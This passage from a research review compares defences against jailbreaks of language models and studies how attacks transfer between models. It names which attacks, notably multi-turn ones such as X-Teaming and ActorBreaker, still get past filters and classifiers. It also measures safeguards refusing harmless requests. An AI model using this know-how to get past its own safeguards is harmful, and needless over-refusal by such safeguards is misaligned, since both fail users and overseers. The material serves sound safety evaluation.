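Hong and colleagues treated each combination of safeguard and model as a single system and attacked it with the same 100 harmful requests as before. They then gave it 100 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, which test knowledge and accuracy, and 200 harmless open-ended prompts from FollowBench and IFEval, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

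| Models | Safeguard | Violation rate under attack, before and after | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refusals of harmless open-ended prompts | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Output filter | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 | +29.5 | 9.1 |
| Hosted | Back-translation | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | +2.6 | 15.1 |
| Hosted | Input filter | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 | +35.9 | 5.6 |
| Hosted | Perturbation guard (JailGuard) | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 | +26.4 | 79.9 |
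| Hosted | Randomized smoothing (SmoothLLM) | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | +0.4 | 104.4 |
| Open-weight | Output filter | 37.9% → 2.5% | −34.0 | +28.8 | 9.1 |
| Open-weight | Risk routing (PrimeGuard) | 37.9% → 6.9% | −4.0 | +2.3 | 23.7 |
| Open-weight | Perplexity filter | 37.7% → 34.9% | −0.8 | +0.3 | 1.2 |
| Open-weight | Gradient screening (GradSafe) | 38.3% → 36.8% | −3.0 | +0.5 | 12.1 |
| Open-weight | Safety-prompt tuning (RPO) | 37.9% → 41.2% | −1.8 | +2.8 | 12.8 |

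The hosted models got 89.2% of the multiple-choice questions right with no safeguard added, so the output filter left them at about 29%.

The two filters interfere with harmless requests because they match listed words and phrases without accounting for meaning. The output filter checks whether an answer looks like a refusal, then searches it for forbidden phrases and replaces any answer it flags with a fixed refusal. The input filter also includes a refusal check and removes listed words such as "bomb" and "kill" from the request. The filters therefore treat a history question about the atomic bomb much like a request to build one.

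Rare words like these can't fully explain the losses, which Hong and colleagues attribute to this design. The output filter raised refusals of harmless multiple-choice questions on hosted models by 68 points, and few general-knowledge questions lead to answers about bombs or killing. Either the phrase list contains much more common wording or the refusal check often gives wrong results. In both cases, the losses come from a crude filter, and a strict filter that took account of meaning might cause much smaller ones.

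Refusal rates alone would miss much of the input filter's effect on accuracy. On open-weight models, the filter cut multiple-choice accuracy by 55.2 points but hardly changed the refusal rate on those questions. The models kept answering, presumably from questions with parts missing.

Back-translation reduced accuracy even more, while adding few refusals. It uses the model's answer to reconstruct the prompt that likely produced it, in order to expose any disguised request. A one-letter answer such as B gives almost no information about the question, which may be why the hosted models' accuracy fell to about 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

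Risk routing is the best evidence in this experiment that a low violation rate doesn't require such a large loss of accuracy. PrimeGuard, the risk-routing method, estimates the intent and risk of each request and handles it accordingly. On the same open-weight models, the violation rate was 2.5% with the output filter and 6.9% with PrimeGuard, but the filter lowered accuracy by 34 points and PrimeGuard by only four. Few operators would give up another 30 points of accuracy to reduce the violation rate by 4.4 points.

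The four-point figure understates the loss in performance, though. PrimeGuard's scores fell by 11.7 points on FollowBench and 9.9 on IFEval, which test open-ended work, and most people use chat assistants for that kind of work rather than for multiple-choice tests.

Randomized smoothing, which queries the model with several randomly altered copies of the prompt, lowered the hosted models' accuracy by only 2.8 points. On open-weight models, accuracy rose by 1.4 points, so changes of this size may be due to chance. But most attacks still succeeded against this method, and it was the slowest of the nine methods. The perplexity filter and GradSafe, which looks for telltale patterns in the model's gradients, also had little effect on accuracy, but they stopped even fewer attacks.

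Like the undefended averages, all of these defended rates understate what an attacker with the best method could do.

### Safeguards that backfire

One of the nine safeguards made the average violation rate go up. RPO adds a specially optimised safety text to each prompt, and with it the rate on open-weight models rose from 37.9% to 41.2%. Hong and colleagues traced this by following individual requests, as they had done for attacks:

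defence gain = (share of requests that went from harmful to safe) − (share that went from safe to harmful)

Hong and colleagues call the second share "defence backfire". For RPO it was 17.7%. Since the overall gain was −3.2 points, results must have improved for about 14.5% of requests. RPO therefore changed many answers, slightly more of them for the worse. It cut the violation rate by 36.2 points for each of two attacks and raised it by 14.6 to 25.5 points for four others. It even backfired on 19.5% of the harmful requests when they were put plainly.

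Whether RPO does harm on balance depends on the judge. With the HarmBench judge, the violation rate fell by 0.8 points (95% confidence interval from a 2.3-point fall to a 0.7-point rise). With a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, the rate fell by 2.0 points. The evidence that RPO doesn't help much is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes models less safe.

Small backfire rates may be noise. The output filter can only replace answers with refusals, so it shouldn't be able to turn a safe answer into a harmful one, yet its backfire rate on hosted models was 1.0%. This is probably due to variation between runs or the judge's errors. GradSafe's rate of 9.5% is harder to explain as noise. A screening method should also only pass or block, so something else in the set-up may have changed the models' answers.

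Wang and colleagues also found that randomized smoothing can make attacks more successful. They tested 13 guardrail configurations on Llama 3 8B, and SmoothLLM performed worst, raising the average violation rate from 23.7% to 30.3%. Nearly all of the increase came from one multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Against GCG, the kind of attack for which smoothing seems best suited, the rate fell from 13% to 2%, so testing on GCG alone would have made SmoothLLM look effective.

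### Five other defences

Xu and colleagues tested five defences against 13 attacks on two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Two of the five defences were input filters, and none acted while the model was writing its answer. The success rates below are simple averages over the 13 attacks, so an attack that rarely worked even without a defence counts as much as one that nearly always did.

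| Defence | What it does | Average success rate on Mistral | Average success rate on Llama 3 | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Screens prompts by the internal values they produce in a model | 88% | 92% | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.23 |
| CircuitBreaker | Trains the model further | 71% | 77% | 0 | None | 0.21 |
| LlamaGuard | Classifies the prompt with a separate model | 69% | 58% | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.82 |
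| Aligner | Rewrites the answer with a separate model | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.68 |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 31% | 91% | 87 | None | 1.36 |

How well a defence works can depend heavily on the model it protects. SelfReminder, for example, works better on Llama 3 than on Mistral. Xu and colleagues think this is because its instructions reinforce existing safety training, which is strong in Llama 3 but limited in Mistral.

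They conclude that filters acting before the model answers work best. The table supports this for Hidden State Guard, but LlamaGuard also acts before the answer and did worse than CircuitBreaker on both models. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo use a model to write attack prompts, which tend to read like ordinary text. LlamaGuard stopped none of their successful attacks on Llama 3, while Hidden State Guard stopped 97% and 100% of them, respectively. Hidden State Guard seems to do better because it reads internal values instead of relying on the wording.

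The defences also seem to reduce usefulness much less here than in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Hidden State Guard, SelfReminder and LlamaGuard caused little or no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. CircuitBreaker caused a small loss, and Aligner did worse because its rewriting sometimes spoils a correct answer. However, apart from one set of general questions, the tasks were logic, arithmetic, probability and calculus problems, which even a weak filter is unlikely to mistake for attacks. The results show that these defences interfere little with ordinary work, unlike Hong and colleagues' word filters, but they don't show how the defences handle harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses.

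Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from a collection called OR-Bench. One of the two versions of SelfDefend, which uses a second copy of a model to check whether a request is harmful, wrongly blocked 22.1% of them. On a set of ordinary instructions, the highest rate was 8.3%, for GradientCuff. A safeguard's over-refusal rate, like its violation rate, thus depends on which prompts are used to test it.

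### The attacks that remain

Hidden State Guard stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks, on both models. (The paper's text has nine out of eleven, but its table lists thirteen.) One of the two exceptions is ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation. On Llama 3, it succeeded 68% of the time with no added defence, and Hidden State Guard's success rate against it was 45.5%. To find what is left, multiply the undefended rate by the share of attacks that the defence doesn't stop:

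defended rate = undefended rate × (1 − defence success rate) = 68% × (1 − 0.455) ≈ 37%

The best defence in the experiment therefore still let this attack succeed more than a third of the time. On Mistral, the same calculation gives 52%. Both results are approximate because they use the undefended rate from the paper's main experiment, and the defence experiment may have had a slightly different baseline. The paper reports a success rate of 45.51%, which doesn't exactly match any whole number out of the 136 original successes.

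The other exception is a single-message attack that translates requests into other languages. By the same calculation, it still succeeded about 24% of the time on Llama 3 and 38% on Mistral. Long conversations succeeded more often against this kind of filter on both models.

Wang and colleagues found that nearly every guardrail they tried failed to stop X-Teaming, an attack in which several cooperating models plan and revise a conversation with the target. The attack succeeded 91% of the time on Llama 3 with no guardrail, and between 91 and 97% of the time with 11 of the 13 guardrail configurations. It succeeded 92% of the time with GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step about each prompt before deciding whether to block it and had the lowest average violation rate of the guardrails.

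X-Teaming also distorts the averages. GuardReasoner cut the average success rate over all nine attacks from 23.7% to 13.5%, but it did nothing against X-Teaming. Over the other eight attacks, the average fell from about 15% to under 4%. These rates are on the low side compared with those of other teams because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer five out of five for harmfulness.

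Attacks spread over several messages are hard to screen partly because each message can look harmless by itself, and a filter that checks messages one at a time can't assess the whole request. Xu and colleagues add that most safety training uses short exchanges, so models get less training in refusing late in a long conversation. The 2.7% success rate that Hong and colleagues report with defenses on covers only single-turn attacks, so it excludes the multi-turn attacks that other teams found hardest to stop.

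Only GradientCuff reduced X-Teaming's success rate by much, and 64% of the attacks still succeeded. GradientCuff detects attacks by measuring how the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt is altered slightly. It also blocked ordinary instructions more often than any other guardrail and was one of the two slowest.

Even these results may be too favourable to the safeguards. Hong and colleagues ran attacks that learn from the model's answers against the guarded system, but they used the same attack methods for every safeguard. Wang and colleagues tailored three of their attacks to the model but not to the guardrail. Xu and colleagues call for tests of defences like Hidden State Guard against attackers who know that the defence reads internal values. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt their methods to a particular defence can get past it. An attack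 success rate measured with fixed attacks on a defended system is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Adding layers

The reviews disagree about how well several safeguards work together. Hakim and colleagues find that more than 15% of attacks often still succeed. Correia and colleagues write that combining safety training, careful system prompts and filters on input and output "tends to be highly effective" without much loss of performance.

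The difference may be mostly in wording, since a combination that stopped 80% of attacks could fit both descriptions. Neither description comes with an experiment that would settle the matter. Correia and colleagues also found no study that combined all the kinds of defence in their classification, and they say the full potential of doing so is unknown.

Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose an operator of Llama 3 uses both SelfReminder and Hidden State Guard, and suppose that whether one of them stops an attack has no bearing on whether the other does. SelfReminder fails to stop 37.8% of ActorBreaker's successful attempts and Hidden State Guard fails to stop 54.5%. The share of attacks that still succeed would be:

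68% × 0.378 × 0.545 ≈ 14%

On Mistral, where SelfReminder is weak, the result is 44%. These estimates are probably too low, because an attack that hides its purpose well enough to pass one safeguard is more likely to pass another. Hakim and colleagues' figure of over 15% is therefore quite believable for attacks of this kind, although the calculation doesn't show where the figure came from. It would be much too high for the single-message attacks that Hidden State Guard nearly always stops.

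Layering filters also blocks more harmless requests. If two filters each block 5% of harmless requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block almost 10%. An operator can avoid this by requiring both filters to agree before blocking a request, but then an attacker has to fool only one of them.

### Does strict protection have to be expensive?

The best evidence on strict protection settings comes from safeguards designed for commercial use. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has developed classifiers that check conversations against written principles about what is allowed. They are strict in that they are meant to withstand universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a range of forbidden questions.

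*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's free and paying users. By comparison, Hong and colleagues' output filter raised refusals of harmless open-ended prompts by 29.5 points. Running the model with the classifiers took an estimated 23.7% more computation than running it alone, assuming an efficient implementation that avoids processing the same text twice. To limit the extra computation, the developers built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

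In automated tests, the classifiers also remained effective against attack strategies that were not in their training data. This is a fairer test than using attacks from that data, and a fixed list of words would probably fail it.

The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses even less compute. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal values and monitors every exchange while the model is writing. The second stage is a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

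An arrangement like this can use a strict first stage without refusing many harmless requests, because exchanges flagged by the probe go to a second classifier instead of being refused. If the probe flagged, say, 5% of harmless exchanges and the second classifier cleared 99% of those, users would see refusals on 5% × 1% = 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The second classifier, which needs more compute, would run on only one harmless exchange in 20. The probe has to be set strictly because any attack it misses never reaches the more accurate second classifier.

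The real system refused 0.05% of queries in production. It added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did. If the previous generation needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone, as the 2025 version did, the new system needs less than 1% more.

Some of the queries refused in production were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless queries refused could be even lower than one in 2,000. But most people never ask about anything near a forbidden subject, and the refusal rate among those who do can be much higher than the average over all traffic. The results on OR-Bench suggest that this difference can be large, so the average is a poor guide to how often a researcher working close to those subjects would be refused.

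The security results are harder to compare with the violation rates in the SoKs, which measure how often a finished attack succeeds. Anthropic had red-teamers try to get answers to eight target questions, and they found about one high-risk vulnerability per 198,000 queries (0.00505 per thousand). This rate reflects how much work an attack takes. It counts every query, including failed attempts, so it will be far lower than the share of requests that an attacker eventually gets answered.

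No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, but to qualify, a method had to get answers to all eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. A full answer to the one question an attacker cared about wouldn't count. In their experiment, Hong and colleagues instead count each harmful answer as a violation.

In another respect, the test was more demanding than those in the SoKs, because red-teamers can see what the classifiers block and change their approach, which a fixed set of attacks can't do. The subtitle of the 2025 paper refers to "thousands of hours" of red-teaming. But the developer was testing its own product, and the tests give no violation rate for the 20 attacks that Hong and colleagues used or the 13 that Xu and colleagues used. They are strong evidence that a strict safeguard can leave ordinary users almost undisturbed, but weaker evidence of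 how many individual harmful requests would still get through.

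## How much do attacks transfer from one model to another?

Xu and colleagues built prompts against one model and sent them unchanged to another. Averaged across 13 attacks, about 22% of the prompts got forbidden answers from the new model, compared with about 46% from the model they were built for. Some attacks kept about three-quarters of their original success rate, while one lost nearly nine-tenths. However, all the new models were open-weight. The best recent evidence on commercial models comes from public competitions that mix jailbreaks with prompt injections.

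### Text, strategy and procedure

Authors use "transfer" for three different results:

- The same text works elsewhere. An attacker copies a prompt that worked on one model, and it also works on another.
- The same strategy works after rewriting. The attacker keeps the idea behind a successful prompt but changes the wording to suit a new model or request.
- The same automated procedure works when rerun. The attacker starts again on the new model with the same software, which may produce a quite different prompt.

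An attacker who copies a prompt from one model to another can do all the experimenting on the source model, so the company that runs the target sees only the finished prompt. Rerunning the attack procedure on the target usually involves many failed attempts, which the company may notice. A high success rate for reruns is therefore weak evidence that a copied prompt would work.

### Transfer rate and transfer ratio

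Xu and colleagues' two basic measures build on the violation rate. The transfer rate is the violation rate on the target model of prompts built against the source model. The transfer ratio compares it with the attack's success on the source:

transfer ratio = transfer rate / violation rate on the source model

If 40 of 100 prompts succeed on the source model and 20 succeed on the target model, the transfer rate is 20% and the transfer ratio is 0.5.

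This rate includes prompts that failed on the source but worked on the target. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt only if it works on both. If 15 of the 20 prompts that worked on the target had also worked on the source, the transfer rate by this definition would be 15%. The same test would give 37.5% if the rate were the share of prompts that worked on the source and also worked on the target (15 of 40).

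None of them subtracts the rate at which the target answers the same requests without an attack. If the target would have answered 10 of the 100 requests when asked plainly, the attack may not have caused up to half of its 20 violations.

Cai and colleagues used their stricter definition to study transfer from large models to very small ones. They generated 30,000 prompts with three attacks on three large open-weight models, then tried them on six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. The rates varied with the small model and the attack. Collecting up to 35 answers to each prompt instead of one made little difference, and sometimes lowered the rate. Their formula averages over the answers rather than counting a prompt as successful when any one answer is a violation, so extra tries give the attacker no advantage.

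### How evenly an attack succeeds

The concentration index measures whether an attack's success is spread over many models or confined to a few. Xu and colleagues adapted it from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. To calculate it, divide the attack's violation rate on each model by the sum of its rates on all the models, square each of these shares, and add up the squares:

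concentration index = (a₁/A)² + (a₂/A)² + … + (a_N/A)², where A = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N

An attack that works on only one model scores 1. If an attack works equally well on all N models, each model's share is 1/N, so the attack scores N × (1/N)² = 1/N. This is the lowest possible score, and with ten models it is 0.10.

In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, LLM-Adaptive and ActorBreaker have similar average rates but different indices. LLM-Adaptive automatically searches for a prompt that works, and ActorBreaker spreads a request over several turns.

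| Model | LLM-Adaptive | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.0% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 69.5% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.0% | 64.5% |
| Sum of rates | 578 | 614 |
| Concentration index | 0.16 | 0.11 |

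LLM-Adaptive has six shares of about one-sixth each, and the other four are close to zero. The squares of its shares add up to 0.164, close to the 0.167 that six equal shares would give. ActorBreaker's shares range from 4% for Gemini to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B, and their squares add up to 0.108.

The index is easier to read upside down. Dividing 1 by it gives the number of equally vulnerable models that would produce the same score, which is 6.1 for LLM-Adaptive and 9.3 for ActorBreaker. (One caption in the paper describes low values as greater concentration, which reverses the paper's own definition.)

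An attack can have a low index and still be weak. One that succeeds 1% of the time on every model would have the best possible index, 0.10. BON, which makes many small random changes to a prompt, and LLM-Adaptive both have an index of 0.16, but BON's average success rate is 18%, compared with 58% for LLM-Adaptive.

A single model can also change the index noticeably. LLM-Adaptive's success rate on Qwen2.5-Max was 74% on the fresh set of requests, up from 0%. Across the nine models tested on that set, the attack's index is 0.14, equivalent to about seven models.

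Xu and colleagues ran each attack from scratch on each of the ten models. The index therefore measures whether a procedure works when rerun, and ActorBreaker's low score doesn't show that a conversation copied from one model would work on another.

### Copying prompts to three new models

Xu and colleagues tested copied text by building prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and trying them on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They report one average transfer rate and one average transfer ratio for each attack. In the table below, the source rates are averages from the main experiment, and the last column is the average transfer rate divided by the average source rate.

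| Attack | Average source rate | Average transfer rate | Average ratio, as reported | Ratio of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 74.3% | 43.4% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| PAP | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| ReNeLLM | 78.5% | 32.3% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| ActorBreaker | 63.1% | 30.6% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 41.4% | 30.0% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 43.9% | 22.9% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
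| Multijail | 30.0% | 19.2% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| CodeAttacker | 52.9% | 18.0% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DrAttack | 26.1% | 11.4% | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| GPTFuzzer | 50.0% | 7.8% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| BON | 18.4% | 4.1% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| CipherChat | 29.3% | 3.7% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

An attack's success on its source model poorly predicts how well its prompts transfer to other models. GPTFuzzer did better than PAP on the source models, but its prompts worked less than a quarter as often as PAP's on the targets. LLM-Adaptive had the highest transfer rate, even though its success in the ten-model experiment was among the most concentrated on certain models. It fails on a few well-protected models, none of which was a target here.

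Xu and colleagues classify five of the attacks (PAP, Flip, Multijail, CodeAttacker and CipherChat) as needing no feedback from the model under attack, so the choice of source model has little or no effect on the prompts. The transfer rates for these attacks are in effect ordinary violation rates on three more models.

The choice of targets limits the conclusions much more. All three targets are open-weight models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and two come from the same families as two of the sources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears only as a source. The experiment can show that prompts built against a strong commercial model work on small open ones, but an attacker would usually want to build a prompt on a small open model and use it on a commercial service.

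### Ratios above 1

A transfer ratio above 1 means that the prompts worked better on the target than on the source. This can easily happen when the source is better protected. An attack that keeps revising its prompts against Claude may fail nearly every time, while many of the failed prompts would have worked on a weaker model.

All 13 attacks had a lower average success rate on the target models than on the source models. Xu and colleagues nevertheless interpret average ratios above 1 for PAIR, Flip and DrAttack as evidence that these attacks succeed more often on the target than on the source. The average success rates don't support that interpretation. DrAttack has an average ratio of 2.62, but its transfer rate was 11.4%, less than half of its 26.1% average on the source models.

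The discrepancy arises because a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. DrAttack succeeded on five of 200 requests to Claude, or 2.5%. If the prompts it used on Claude worked on 20% of requests to another model, the ratio for that pair would be 8, enough to pull up the average even if every other ratio were well below 1. One more success on Claude would lower that ratio to 6.7.

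The Flip attack has two conflicting success rates on Claude, 26.5% and 5.0%. Its prompts don't depend on the source model, so its transfer rate should be about 22.9% whichever source is used. Dividing that rate by each source model's success rate and averaging the results gives about 0.7 with the higher Claude rate and about 1.6 with the lower one, so a single uncertain measurement determines whether Flip appears to become less or more successful when transferred. Dividing the average transfer rate by the average source rate gives a steadier result, 0.52 with the higher Claude rate and 0.60 with the lower one.

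For the same reason, Flip's ratio can't be evidence that attacking a strong model produces stronger prompts. That explanation is plausible for PAIR, which does revise its prompts in response to the model.

### From the first reports to JailbreakRadar

Interest in copying attack text from one model to another began largely with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG and reported that strings computed on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights the attackers couldn't see. According to Cai and colleagues, strings built on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

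Later researchers found this kind of transfer much less reliable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how well such strings transferred among 13 open models and got inconsistent results. Some of the models were very hard to break even with strings computed directly on them, so there was little success to carry over to other models.

"Universal" can mean that an attack works across different requests or across different models. The word has the first meaning in the GCG paper and in Anthropic's red-teaming. Meade and colleagues use the second in their paper's title, where they deny that the strings work on every model. But they found that most strings computed on their more vulnerable models did carry over to new kinds of harmful request, so an attack can be universal in one sense and not the other. If someone announces a "universal jailbreak"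 without releasing the inputs or the results for each model, outsiders can't tell which meaning applies or test the claim, however many models it names.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of copied text in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, an earlier version of the JailbreakRadar paper. They built prompts on Vicuna with nine attacks and sent them to seven other models. One of the attacks, LLM-Adaptive (which they call LAA), succeeded on all the requests to Vicuna itself.

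| Target | Clean rate | Average of nine copied attacks | LAA, text copied from Vicuna | LAA, rerun on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 58% | 82% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 55% | 99% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 52% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 44% | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 28% | 21% | 88% |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 28% | 36% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 28% | 35% | 55% |

Copying LAA's attack text to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked almost as well as rerunning the attack on them. On Llama 2, copying succeeded 21% of the time and rerunning succeeded 88% of the time. Llama 2 was therefore more vulnerable than GPT-4 to attackers who reran LAA, but far safer against those who only copied its text.

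GCG did much worse in Chu and colleagues' test than in the 2023 paper. Its strings succeeded 87% of the time on Vicuna but only 44% on GPT-3.5 and 36% on GPT-4. Plain requests succeeded just as often on GPT-3.5 and slightly more often on GPT-4. The two tests differed in that Chu and colleagues built their strings on Vicuna alone, used different requests and tested later versions of the commercial models.

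Copied attacks can show an average gain near zero across all requests and still raise the violation rate by about 20 points on the most serious ones, which models normally refuse. Chu and colleagues' questions include many that models usually answer anyway, and on these the copied attacks lowered the violation rate. The average rate over the seven targets fell from 84% for plain requests to 73% with copied attacks on political activities, and from 80% to 57% on adult content. It rose from 3% to 24% on illegal activities and from 4% to 23% on disinformation.

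These gains also varied widely between target models. Copied attacks succeeded on 39% of questions about physical harm against PaLM 2, 22% against GPT-4, and none against Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

The published version of the study also shows how much a copied prompt's success can vary between models from different developers, although it does not present the results as a comparison of copied text. AIM, the role-play prompt from the internet, is a fixed text, so every model received the same wording around each question. Chu and colleagues measured success rates of 100% on DeepSeek-V3, 99% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, 62% on GPT-4, 13% on Llama 2 and zero on Llama 3 and 3.1.

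Attacks can also become less effective when a model is updated. Chu and colleagues repeated their black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 over several months. When OpenAI switched the service to a newer version, most of the attacks became less successful, and the fixed prompts from the internet largely stopped working. PAIR and two other automated attacks, which can be run again on each new version, held up better. Success rates on GPT-4, which stayed on one version during the test, changed little.

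### Public competitions

In competitions, people attack many commercial models under the same rules, which gives organisers thousands of working attacks to try on other models. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held one with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents running on 22 models break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

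The organisers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Some models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks that had worked on nearly any other model. The direction of transfer therefore matters, which is a further reason not to infer from Xu and colleagues' results that attacks on small open models will transfer to strong commercial ones.

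The organisers also selected 4,700 of the successful attacks, covering 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour, and ran this fixed set on 19 models. One attack per behaviour elicited 20 to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behaviour elicited close to 100% for most models. Many of these attacks had originally been aimed at the same models, so part of this success is not transfer. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not included in the competition. This is direct evidence that copied text can break commercial systems that its writers had no chance to test.

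Those percentages are not comparable with the transfer rates in the SoK. The organisers kept only attacks that had already worked somewhere and passed a stricter judge, whereas Xu and colleagues also counted prompts that had failed on the source model. The organisers also counted a behaviour as broken if any of the attacks worked. Ten independent attacks with a 30% chance each would break 97% of behaviours, so a model can fail on nearly every behaviour after ten tries even if most individual attacks don't work.

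Not all of the attacks were jailbreaks. Some participants wrote to the agent directly, and others planted instructions in material it would read. During the competition, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and planted ones in 27.1%. The transfer results combine the two, so the transfer rate for direct attacks alone could be considerably lower.

The same competition's organisers also searched for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked on at least five behaviours and two models. In one case, they only had to replace the harmful task in a fixed template. The template worked on 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the successful attacks, however, were closely tailored to one behaviour and one model.

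Gray Swan's next competition tested only planted instructions, so its results are evidence about prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final answer, which is a harder test than in most jailbreak studies.

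Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours and on several model families. Strategies probably transfer less well by themselves than this suggests, as the organisers acknowledge, because participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it to the next. A strategy that many people copied also had many more chances to succeed than one that its inventor used once.

The organisers also released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. These attacks failed to transfer from an open model to closed ones, the direction that matters most to an attacker without access to a closed model's weights. The 95 are a selection from the successful attacks on Qwen, so they can't be used to estimate how often such transfer fails.

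The models in these transfer tests date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced many of them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the prompt-injection contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The organisers planned new scenarios and current models for each round. People who write new attacks for each model test its resistance to those attacks, but measuring transfer also requires running the old attacks unchanged on the new models.

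## Why do attacks transfer, and why do they often fail to?

A jailbreak built on one model tends to work on another if both process text in similar ways and the second is no better at refusing. It tends to fail if it depends on details of the first model's weights, or if the second model has had stronger safety training. Some of researchers' explanations for this rest on experiments that varied how similar the models were, while others are interpretations of results that could have several causes.

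### Gaps in safety training

The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who describe two ways in which safety training fails.

One proposed explanation for jailbreaks is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to be helpful and also to refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so an attacker can add an instruction that looks harmless but is hard to follow while refusing.

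The other is "mismatched generalization". In pretraining, the main training run, a model learns to understand far more kinds of input than its safety training covers. For example, it may understand a rare language or an encoding but have seen few refusals written in it. Safety training uses much less data and, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), tends to overfit to patterns in that data. Later surveys have extended both ideas. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to the domains of language that training covers, and *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies them to models that accept images.

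Both failures explain why an attack works on a single model. They explain transfer only if models from different developers share them, which is plausible because developers use similar training methods. In that case, appeals to helpfulness should work on most models trained to follow instructions. Disguised requests should work only on models that can interpret them and whose safety training didn't cover the disguise.

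The evidence fits the prediction about disguises fairly well. Hong and colleagues found that small models often misread encoded requests and gave harmless or empty answers. When Xu and colleagues copied prompts between models, those that used persuasion worked nearly ten times as often as those written in cipher.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared attacks in US English and Mexican Spanish and found that two models were less vulnerable in Spanish. The violation rate was 50.5% in English and 32.0% in Spanish for Pixtral Large, and 18.1% and 11.2% for GPT-5. This is the opposite of what we would expect if safety training is mostly in English. Claude showed no clear difference. The effect of language also depended on whether the attack came as text or as an image, and the models ranked differently in the two languages. Different people rated the answers in each language, but a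 more lenient group of raters would have shifted all the scores in the same direction without changing the ranking.

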